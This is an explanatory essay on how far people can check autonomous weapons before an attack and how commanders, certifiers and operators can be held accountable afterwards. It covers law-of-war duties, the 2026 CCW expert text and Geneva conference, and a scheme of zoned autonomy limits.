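# Human checks on weapons in war, and holding people accountable afterwards

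## Where a person can intervene in an attack

Autonomy in weapons means a machine does some of the work of finding, choosing or striking targets that soldiers once did. It is older than artificial intelligence. A land mine explodes under whoever steps on it, and for decades warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically. In recent years machines have taken over more of the work. Software sorts through intelligence and proposes targets for people to approve, and some drones can search for a target after launch and strike it without further command.

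Governments, soldiers and campaigners disagree about what people should have to do in such an attack. Many want a last check, in which a person reviews a particular attack just before it happens and can stop it. Others doubt that anyone can reliably catch a machine's mistake at that moment. They would instead hold an identifiable person or body accountable after the harm, through discipline, a lawsuit or a criminal trial. A third group thinks that this fails too, because commanders seldom face punishment for what a machine did unexpectedly. The dispute is over whether the last check can do what its supporters expect and, if it cannot, whether accountability afterwards can replace it.

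The stage of an attack at which a person can intervene varies considerably from one weapon to another.

### Weapons and loops

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a person once someone has activated it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs such weapons in the American forces, defines them in nearly these words. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set it off, or exactly where and when.

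A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or particular groups of targets, that a person has selected. Under the American definition, it may track and identify possible targets, time its own fire and steer itself through the final dive, as long as the operator decides what to attack. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not "any tank of this model". This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical swarm of drones flying towards a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

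Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous also depends on how people use it. The Pentagon counts a homing missile that finds its target only after launch as semi-autonomous, so long as the crew follow procedures meant to ensure that the seeker, when it switches on, detects only the targets they chose. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under supervision, but according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. The same drone could therefore fall into either class, depending on how its owner runs it.

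A targeting support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. It does not fire, so it belongs to neither class.

People in this field also say that a person is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if they watch and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. Which term applies depends on the process being described. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, illustrates this with adaptive cruise control. A driver who sets it and steers is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of the mechanism that keeps the distance to the car ahead. Military cases are ambiguous in the same way, and DiNapoli cites a former NATO secretary general who counts a person giving only the initial order as out of the loop. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, would abandon these terms. He argues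 in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that "loop" suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary missiles do not have. The terms remain usable if they refer to a single attack on a particular target, because that is what a last check is supposed to review.

### What the law requires of an attacker

Three duties from the law of war apply to every attack, whatever the weapon.

Under the duty of distinction, attackers may target only fighters and military objectives. They may not target civilians unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Warships and tanks meet that test by their nature, but a school or a house meets it only in special circumstances, typically while the enemy is using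 it. If its use is in doubt, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to judge this beforehand, from what is reasonably foreseeable, so a terrible result does not by itself prove a breach.

Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires whoever plans an attack or decides on it to take all feasible steps to confirm that the target is a military objective and that the law does not specially protect it. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. The article also requires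 the attacker to call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC also lists these duties as customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, and requires anyone running the attack to stop it if they learn that something is wrong. It does not require anyone to look at the target in the final minutes. How useful the duty to stop is in practice depends on whether the person running the attack can still learn of a problem and act on it.

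### From intelligence to approval

In an imaginary case, intelligence analysts notice lorries coming and going at a walled compound on the edge of a town and suspect an ammunition store. The joint targeting manual of the U.S. Department of Defense (2018) describes the American process for handling such a case as a six-phase cycle, which begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the damage.

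An analyst nominates the compound, and the staff open an electronic folder for it. When the folder meets a set standard, the compound goes on a list of candidate targets. Intelligence agencies may then vet it, which means checking that it is what the folder describes. The manual reserves this optional step for targets that the commander thinks have a high risk of being misidentified or of also having a civilian use, on the ground that vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. A board or similar body next validates the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The compound is not a target if it is on a separate no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places.

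Specialists then match a weapon to the target and estimate the civilian casualties. Under the manual, that estimate cannot be the only basis for the decision. If the expected harm passes a threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Otherwise the commander of the joint force, or someone with delegated authority, approves a ranked list of targets, and units receive orders to attack them.

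Up to this point people can change almost anything. They can ask for newer pictures, move the aim point, pick a smaller weapon or drop the compound from the list. But they make these decisions from a folder, which can go out of date. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops to the front, which is a lawful target only while it does so. The manual would give the intelligence agencies another chance to voice concerns before the commander decides, "especially if considerable time has passed since the target was validated". When a target turns up during an operation, the whole sequence can run much faster, and the U.S. Department of Defense accepts that the staff may then know the target in less detail before the strike.

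A targeting support system is used in this part of the attack. It might flag the compound from satellite images and intercepted calls and rank it above forty other candidates. The software cannot fire, so a person is in the loop by design and must act before anything happens. That person can reject the proposal or send it back. The screen shows the conclusion and perhaps some of the evidence, but a reviewer who wants to know how old a photograph is, or what the software left out, has to go and find out. Once someone approves the target, the software plays no further part in the attack. If nobody reviews the target again, the last check took place at a desk, possibly days before the explosion, and any later chance to intervene depends on the weapon the commander sends.

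### Launch, flight and impact

Suppose first that the commander sends a cruise missile to the coordinates of the compound, such as the Tomahawk, which American ships and submarines fire at targets on land. Horowitz describes semi-autonomous weapons as roughly the precision-guided weapons of today. The Tomahawk fits that description because a person chose this building and the missile flies to it. The crew can hold fire until launch, but they work from coordinates and a flight plan and do not see the compound.

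The flight can last an hour or more, since the missile travels below the speed of sound and may have hundreds of kilometres to cover. A person can intervene during that time if the missile has the right equipment. The version that entered the fleet in 2004 added a two-way satellite link, according to *Tomahawk* (2025), a page from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command. Controllers can use the link to send the missile to any of fifteen alternative targets stored on board, or to new coordinates. The missile also carries a camera and can circle over an area. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* reports a 2015 test in which a missile from the destroyer USS Gridley took a photograph, sent it to a fleet headquarters and then circled to await instructions.

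Controllers can sometimes use the link to call off a cruise missile in flight, though not in its last seconds, but they need a reason to do so. The missile flies to a point on the map and will hit it whether the building there is an ammunition store or a clinic that moved in last year. If the target folder is wrong, the controllers rely on the same mistaken information. Unless fresh information arrives from a drone overhead, a late report or the missile's own camera, nothing "becomes apparent" and the duty to cancel does not apply.

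Now suppose the commander wants to attack the mobile rocket launchers that the store supplies but does not know where they are. He or she sends a drone that picks its target after launch. One such weapon, the Israeli Harpy, has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Russia deployed another, the V2U, in February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security, it can find, select and attack targets even where jamming has cut the radio link.

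Nobody can validate this weapon's target in advance, because no specific target exists when the attack is approved. The planners have only a kind of target, an area and a period, and before launch they can narrow the target profile, shrink the area or shorten the search. The ICRC therefore holds that the attack begins at activation, and that whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, would be lawful. This standard is hard to meet, and the ICRC concludes that such weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, with limits on duration, area and the number of strikes. The risk to civilians also depends heavily on the target profile. In the ICRC's examples, a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to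 hit a merchant ship, but one built to detect the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit the trucks of fleeing families.

Horowitz also places the human decision before launch but is more comfortable leaving it there. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to search for an enemy aircraft after launch, when no one can overrule it. A commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired, as with the radar-guided missiles that air forces already use; only the seeker is more capable. This is persuasive for a missile in an empty sky, where almost anything that looks like a bomber is one, but less so for a drone searching roads near a town. Horowitz allows that autonomous weapons are easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is.

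Whether anyone can stop the drone in flight depends on the link to its operator and on speed. The ICRC notes that a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time. The operator of a Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected American warships since 1980, switches it to automatic when there are too many incoming missiles for a person to handle, and can switch it off again. A drone with a live video link would likewise leave its operator on the loop, with perhaps a few seconds between target selection and impact. Without a link, the operator is out of the loop from launch and can neither see nor stop the attack. Only limits set beforehand, such as a timer or a self-destruct device, still restrain the weapon. In the ICRC's view, such devices do not by themselves satisfy the duty of precautions. If a feasible alternative weapon would allow someone to intervene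 and so reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require the attacker to choose it.

Operators can't stop a cruise missile without a working link any more than they can stop this drone. But someone looked at the missile's target, the compound, however badly, and decided to destroy it, while no one ever looked at the particular truck that the drone hits.

After the impact a person can only look at the damage, call off a second strike and start asking who made the mistake.

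### Discipline, suit and trial

Accountability afterwards takes three forms, which differ in who can set them going and in what they can do to anyone.

The armed forces start disciplinary proceedings themselves, usually when a superior officer orders an inquiry and acts on its findings. The penalty can be a reprimand, loss of command, rank or pay, or dismissal from the service. Discipline can cover carelessness that falls well short of a war crime. The victims have no part in the decision and may never hear of it.

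Victims or their relatives may try to bring a civil suit against the state, an official or the company that made the weapon or the software, if the law allows a claim against that defendant and a court agrees to hear it. The usual remedy is money. A civil court cannot send anyone to prison for the attack, but it can hold an institution liable, so the claimants don't have to attribute the whole error to one officer.

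A criminal trial needs a prosecutor or, in some military systems, a commander who can send a case to a court-martial. A court-martial is a criminal court run by the armed forces, and it can imprison people. The International Criminal Court in The Hague can try individuals for war crimes where it has jurisdiction and national authorities are unwilling or genuinely unable to act. Victims can file complaints and press for charges, but in most countries they do not decide whether to prosecute. Criminal courts impose the heaviest penalties and demand the most proof, including proof of the mental element, the state of mind that the crime requires.

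In the case of the compound, an investigator might look at several people who handled that target: the analyst who built the folder, the members of the board that validated it, the commander who approved the list, and the controller who had a satellite link and did not use it. In the case of the drone and the truck, the investigator would look at whoever chose the profile, drew the area on the map and gave the order to launch.

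## The case for a person who approves each attack

Supporters of a final human check want a person to stop a mistaken attack before anyone has to investigate it. They make four arguments, only two of which depend on how often people catch machines' mistakes. The first is that a person understands context that software misses, but in ordinary targeting this argument is weak unless the reviewer catches mistakes often. The second is that a person can halt a recurring fault, which requires catching a mistake only occasionally. The other two are that the law places its duties on people and that a machine should not decide that a human being dies.

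### Context

A classifier is software that sorts what a sensor picks up into kinds, such as "truck" or "armed man", by comparing it with patterns learned from examples. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that classifying is not enough in a street fight. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, wrote the piece for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy. In his example, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from the child's behaviour and what they know of the situation, while the classifier has only the pixels and its statistics. Ramos doubts that more data will solve this, because the enemy deliberately tries to look like something else.

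A person may also know something that no sensor in the system measures. Eric Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who declined to report an incoming missile strike although his computers showed one and rated the data as highly reliable. There were no missiles. Petrov later explained that a real American first strike would hardly have consisted of only five. A check like his is worth having even if it succeeds only once in a career, because the mistake it prevents is so enormous. Most attacks don't carry that risk. When a reviewer goes through dozens of proposed targets, knowing the context protects civilians only if the reviewer has time to use that knowledge and often does so.

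Ramos's main evidence is a mistake of his own. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through their scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

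Ramos concludes that lethal decisions must stay with people, but his example is an odd choice because a person did approve the attack, with elite troops, air support and working radios. A second look would probably not have prevented the mistake, since all of that person's sources agreed. Ramos concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. After the shooting, an identifiable officer answered for it, which no machine could have done. Read this way, the story supports accountability afterwards better than it supports a last check.

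Ramos can reply that he wants machines to inform the decision but not make it. He also limits his claim to close ground combat and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The story of human error would still support his case if a classifier would have done worse in the same smoke. Perhaps it would have, but the story can't establish that.

### Repeated faults

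Two hundred drones with the same software are likely to misread a scene in the same way, whereas two soldiers who misread it will often make different mistakes. If the target profile for the enemy's utility trucks also fits the trucks that local farmers drive, every drone will have the same error. A person who must approve each attack has a new chance to notice the error each time a drone selects a farmer's truck.

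Even a reviewer who usually misses a repeated error can limit the number of wrong attacks. Suppose the chance of spotting the error is p each time, and the army grounds the drones at the first catch. On average, (1 − p)/p wrong attacks go ahead before then. A reviewer who spots the error one time in four lets three through on average, and one who spots it one time in ten lets nine through. Without a reviewer, the drones might carry on until somebody inspects the wrecks. This calculation overstates the reviewer's effectiveness, though, because it treats each review as independent. Whatever made the first truck look military will probably make the tenth look military too. A refusal also has to reach someone who recognises a fault in the software and can ground the drones.

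A person on the loop could also provide this benefit, without approving each attack in advance. A cap on the number of strikes each drone may make could provide it too, though more crudely.

### Duties under the law

The law of war binds states and individuals but not machines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the international talks on these weapons, told Reuters (via ThePrint) that some governments fear this leaves a gap. Someone has to judge whether an attack's expected harm to civilians is excessive. If the weapon chooses the target, it may be that nobody made that judgement about that particular attack.

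Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, adds that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. Jensen and Sharp expect armies to use autonomous weapons and think they can do so lawfully, but they similarly write that commanders who cannot at least turn a weapon off cannot be responsible for it when it goes astray.

The case for a human reviewer does not depend on the reviewer being right often. The duty to take precautions in attack is a duty to do what is feasible, so someone who checks carefully and still gets it wrong may have complied. But the reviewer must be able to check, because a person who approves an attack with no time and no information has not made the judgement.

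The law leaves open when a person must judge, which is a difficulty for supporters of a last check. Jensen and Sharp report that some lawyers go further and hold that the law requires competent and reasonable analysis, but not that a human being do it. Even someone who rejects that view can hold that the human judgement takes place when the weapon is activated, as the ICRC does. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC argued that the need for control should guide any treaty, even one that does not list "human control" as a requirement. The legal argument shows that a person must decide on the use of force, but not that someone must decide again shortly before each impact.

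### The decision to kill

The moral argument for human approval would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. In a 2023 joint appeal quoted in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an ICRC expert objects that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The underlying idea seems to be that whoever kills a person should have a reason that concerns that person, and a match between sensor readings and a stored profile is not such a reason.

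Anyone who holds this view has to accept that if a machine could tell fighters from civilians better than exhausted infantry can, refusing to use it would get people killed, some of them civilians. Supporters may answer that no such machine exists for a crowded street. That may be true, but it is the argument from context again, and it needs evidence. Supporters also have to explain why they object less to a missile that homes in on a warship and drowns its crew. The usual answer is that the missile seeks a ship and not a person. This distinction makes little difference to the crew, but a treaty could use it.

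The moral argument depends on whether the reviewer actually decides anything, not on how often they catch an error. An officer who approves a new target every few seconds leaves the decision almost entirely to the machine.

### Every attack, or limits on the weapon

The strict demand is that a person approve every attack. Under a looser demand, people limit in advance what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and someone supervises it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the talks asked governments whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target.

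The best-known supporters of human control mostly ask for less than a person's approval of each attack. The ICRC (2026) states that its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". It would ban those whose effects their users cannot predict and those that target people, and regulate the rest. In *Autonomous weapons*, the ICRC calls for the rest to have limits on target, place and duration, and a supervisor who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon could meet all these conditions without anyone approving its individual strikes.

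The ICRC comes much closer to the strict demand when the target is a human being. Its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. Under such a ban, armies could attack people only with weapons whose targets a person had selected. That person might select the target an hour before impact, so the ban would not quite guarantee a last check. The paper's reasons are more practical than talk of moral lines would suggest. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would reliably spare civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published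 on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, urges governments to revisit a specific ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

Stop Killer Robots takes a position close to the ICRC's, perhaps slightly stricter. It wants a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control and prohibits autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. But it would accept "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as another name for the same thing, and control that varies with context need not mean that a person approves each strike. Of the people in this debate, Ramos comes closest to demanding such approval, but only for close ground combat.

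### What the government experts agreed in 2026

Governments negotiate on these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as land mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A group of government experts spent three years on a text about autonomous weapons and adopted it on 4 September 2026.

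EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the definition of these systems, which covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that the definition depends on a system's capability, not its purpose. He said it includes a system that chooses for itself within a class of targets, which he distinguished from an attack on a particular formation that the attackers have picked out. The Pentagon's directive makes much the same distinction. Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis, sees a problem with the loose phrase "operating together". In a network of sensors and software, a component might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because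 it could supply one with data.

The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the experts ended with "control and human judgment". According to another automatic United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original word order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, gives the fullest account of what governments think they agreed to. In it, Italy's delegate described control and judgement that people exercise "directly or indirectly". Turkey had already stated that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase, or as creating any standard beyond existing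 law. The experts therefore settled on the looser demand, and their text is not binding.

Supporters of stronger rules did not get much of what they wanted. The July draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it dropped an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

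The experts also dealt with accountability. During the drafting, one delegation welcomed the provisions that accountability cannot pass to a machine and that these systems should operate within "a responsible chain of human control and command", according to a United Nations transcript. Governments could agree that people must answer for these weapons, but not on how to hold them to account. France afterwards listed how to put accountability into practice among the subjects still missing from the report.

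### The American and Russian objections

The United States objects to a fixed standard of human control over weapons, but it does not argue that machines should decide alone. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani set out its position in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The experts' final wording attaches "human" to "judgment" and not to "control", perhaps deliberately. The Americans argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input in real time than a drone circling over a city in search of a target. They also argue that existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that a fixed standard would handicap forces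 whose enemies ignore it. In their view, too much attention to technical control can obscure the rule that commanders and operators answer for lethal decisions.

These are good objections to a strict rule for all weapons, since the Phalanx, for example, could not work under one. The objections are much weaker against limits that vary with the weapon and the place, which the ICRC proposes. But a flexible standard can end up requiring very little. Mako and Al-Thani cite reports from Gaza that operators spent about twenty seconds on each target the software proposed.

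Russia told the United Nations preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence, and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It also said such weapons can reduce the harm of war. Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said each state should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. Under that approach, a government could count setting a weapon's target area and time limit as human control, and no other state could object that it had broken an agreed standard.

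### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's members began their review conference on 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty. Halfway through the conference, the group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed 98 that supported or were open to negotiating one. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

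Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that majority gave way. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and neither was in the draft by half past three.

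The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST reports that the United States had favoured voluntary norms. It also reports that the Swiss presidency defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Governments will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol only after it has been drafted, and Russia and the United States could each veto that decision.

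## The case for answerable commanders instead of a last check

The experts in Geneva allowed for people to control a weapon through decisions they make before launch. Some writers on military law and ethics think those decisions should matter most. In their view, a person who approves each attack during battle adds little protection, and the law should hold responsible the people who designed, certified and deployed the weapon. Most would keep some human supervision but object to treating it as the main safeguard.

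Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the war in Ukraine has effectively killed the rule that a person must approve every attack. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, reaches a similar conclusion in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Combined, their argument has five steps:

1. A last check works only if the reviewer has a working link to the weapon, time to decide, attention to spare and information that the machine lacks.
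2. Combat takes these away.
3. So the last check cannot be the main safeguard against a machine's mistakes.
4. Responsibility must attach to choices that people really make.
5. So it should attach to the people who design, certify, authorise and deploy the weapon.

### What a reviewer needs

Carey names the link, the time and the attention as conditions. The condition about information comes from Santoro, who defends it with the white van problem. Intelligence connects a threat with a white van, and when one appears, operators can judge it only by its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition, which gets worse under stress and fatigue. Some people object that every battle is new, but Santoro replies that a situation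 too strange for a model trained on extensive data will probably be too strange for a hurried operator as well.

This overlooks facts that reach a person but not the machine. If a village elder phoned an hour ago to say that a wedding party would be travelling in white vans, the soldier who took the call knows something that engineers could not have built into the machine. Even a reviewer who sees only what the machine sees can help, as long as the two make different mistakes, which is why hospitals have two doctors read the same scan. Santoro's condition is therefore too strong, though the other three look right for any check on a weapon in flight.

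Carey supports step 2 with evidence from the front in Ukraine. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the line where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts the operator's link to the drone, so the operator's part often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres before impact. When the link holds, operators report that attacks come faster than they can properly review them.

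That is convincing for small drones near a front line, but many attacks happen in other conditions. Carey notes that a fibre-optic cable gives a drone a link nobody can jam, and that soldiers can still approve attacks deliberately where the enemy cannot interfere. People can review a planned strike on a building before launch, when they need no link to a weapon. If reviewers in an office get twenty seconds for each target, as reports from Gaza describe, their commanders chose that pace and could choose a slower one, so someone should answer for the lack of time.

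### How bad the check has to be

Showing that the last check is imperfect is not enough to establish step 3. The argument depends on the check being unreliable, meaning that it misses so many mistakes that most of the protection has to come from somewhere else. Suppose a weapon would make 50 wrong attacks in 1,000, and a reviewer catches one mistake in five. That reviewer is unreliable in this sense but still prevents ten wrong attacks, and the 40 that go ahead are no reason to give up that benefit. How often real reviewers catch mistakes has to be tested by experiment.

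Abolishing the check would require an even stronger premise. Carey offers one, writing that a safeguard which survives only in ideal conditions is worse than none. He says operators who approve targets in seconds are often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

A check is worse than nothing only if it makes the attack slower or riskier, or makes somebody else less careful. Suppose the officials who certify the weapon know that a person will approve each attack and therefore accept a version that errs 70 times in 1,000. If the reviewer catches 14 of those errors, 56 wrong attacks go ahead, six more than with the stricter weapon and no reviewer. In general, if a reviewer catches a share c of the mistakes, the check does net harm once it lets the weapon's error rate grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − c). That factor is 1.25 for a reviewer who catches a fifth of the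 mistakes and 5 for one who catches four-fifths. Carey's remark is therefore plausible about rushed reviewers but not about competent ones. An army could also avoid the problem by certifying each weapon as if nobody would review its attacks.

Santoro would keep human oversight during operations. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a pattern of attacks that drifts from what its designers expected, and step in then. He rejects only the idea that they can reliably overrule individual decisions under extreme time pressure.

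### Whose choices count

Step 4 is hard to dispute as a rule about blame. It would be unfair to punish an operator for missing in two seconds what a staff had missed in two weeks. But armed forces sometimes hold people responsible for events they did not choose, as when a navy removes a captain whose ship collided while he was asleep. A state can also pay for harm that none of its officials intended. So step 4 limits whom it is fair to punish but does not settle who should pay compensation.

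Step 4 does not fully support step 5. Excluding people who had no real choice still leaves many who did. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* sorts them by stage. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide where, against what and for how long to use the weapon. Operators guide, observe and stop it, and in some ways have the least control of the three. The article concludes that no single actor bears all the responsibility. That is probably accurate, but it makes accountability harder, because an investigator may find a dozen people who each have a small share of the responsibility and nobody whose share justifies a penalty.

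### Control in the design

Santoro places the main control over a weapon in its design, because every targeting system has to trade missed targets against attacks on harmless ones. Suppose a hundred white vans pass along a road and five of them carry explosives. On a cautious setting, a weapon might attack three of the five and one harmless van, while on an aggressive setting it might attack all five and twelve harmless ones. Since no setting removes both errors, someone has to decide how many civilian deaths to accept in order to stop more of the bombs. Santoro thinks the army should decide this beforehand, in line with its doctrine, its rules of engagement and the law, because operators under fire would each strike the balance differently.

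Santoro would then grade blame as military justice already does, distinguishing between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. He would apply these grades to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys the system. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would bear less blame than one who cut corners or ignored a known fault, and a procurement officer who evaluated the product rigorously would bear less than one who barely looked at it.

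The law limits how much an army can settle when it designs a weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) explain in *Out of the Loop* that the legal review of a new weapon generally cannot cover proportionality, because that depends on the civilians nearby and the military advantage at the time. A weapon setting that is acceptable on an empty desert road may be unlawful outside a market, so somebody closer to the attack has to make that judgement.

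Grading also has a drawback, which critics call a responsibility gap. If the engineers, the buyers and the commander all followed their procedures and the weapon still hit a van full of children, Santoro's scheme would treat each of them as having made an honest mistake, with little or no penalty.

### Limits by place and time

Carey brings the decision closer to the attack by letting commanders vary a weapon's autonomy from place to place. Before the weapon acts, a commander selects its program, which sets the kinds of target it may attack, the rules it applies and its degree of autonomy. Captains of warships with the Aegis air-defence system already do this, choosing among prepared sets of rules instead of approving each interception. But a ship is slow and largely defensive, whereas an attack drone may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one flight. If jamming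 has cut the link, its commander can't change the program on the way.

Carey therefore adds a map on which the commander divides the area into cells, classifies the risk in each and sets a ceiling on autonomy there for a fixed period. Each weapon has a certified rating for the tasks it can perform. The drone carries the map and tracks its position and the time with its own instruments, so it can change mode at a boundary without receiving a message. When the period ends, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode. Armies already use no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which are grid squares that a commander opens and closes to attack at set times.

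Suppose a colonel is hunting rocket launchers with drones and sets limits for three areas, valid from four until six in the morning.

- **The marsh.** Recent pictures show no civilians and no friendly troops. A drone certified to recognise launchers may attack them on its own.
- **The village.** Some residents have stayed. Drones may search, but an operator must approve each attack, so a drone without a link cannot attack.
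- **The hospital and the streets around it.** Only weapons with a higher rating may attack on their own. The colonel has none, so every attack needs direct human control.

If something goes wrong, Carey would have investigators ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly, whether the certification was honest and whether the limits suited the operation. In the colonel's case, different people would be answerable for these things.

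| What went wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|
| A drone hits families sheltering in the marsh. Reports about them had reached the staff a day earlier. | The officer who classified the marsh as empty, and the colonel if she saw the reports |
| A drone mistakes a hay trailer in the marsh for a launcher. Tests had revealed this fault, but the certifier ignored it. | The certifier, or the manufacturer if it hid the results |
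| Jamming throws off a drone's navigation by 600 metres, and it attacks an ambulance beside the hospital. | The certifier, if the certificate understated the likely drift; the colonel, if she drew the boundary too close for a drone with that much drift |
| An operator approves a wrong attack in the village after a glance at the screen. | The operator, if there was time to look; whoever assigned one operator twelve drones, if there was not |
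| Families enter the marsh at half past four, after the last reconnaissance flight. Everyone had followed the rules. | Possibly nobody |

The colonel's map keeps a last check in two of the three areas, the ones where there are civilians. Carey's scheme thus keeps the last check, but only in places where an army can accept holding fire when the check is impossible. The military disadvantage is that launchers in the village are safe from any drone that has lost its link.

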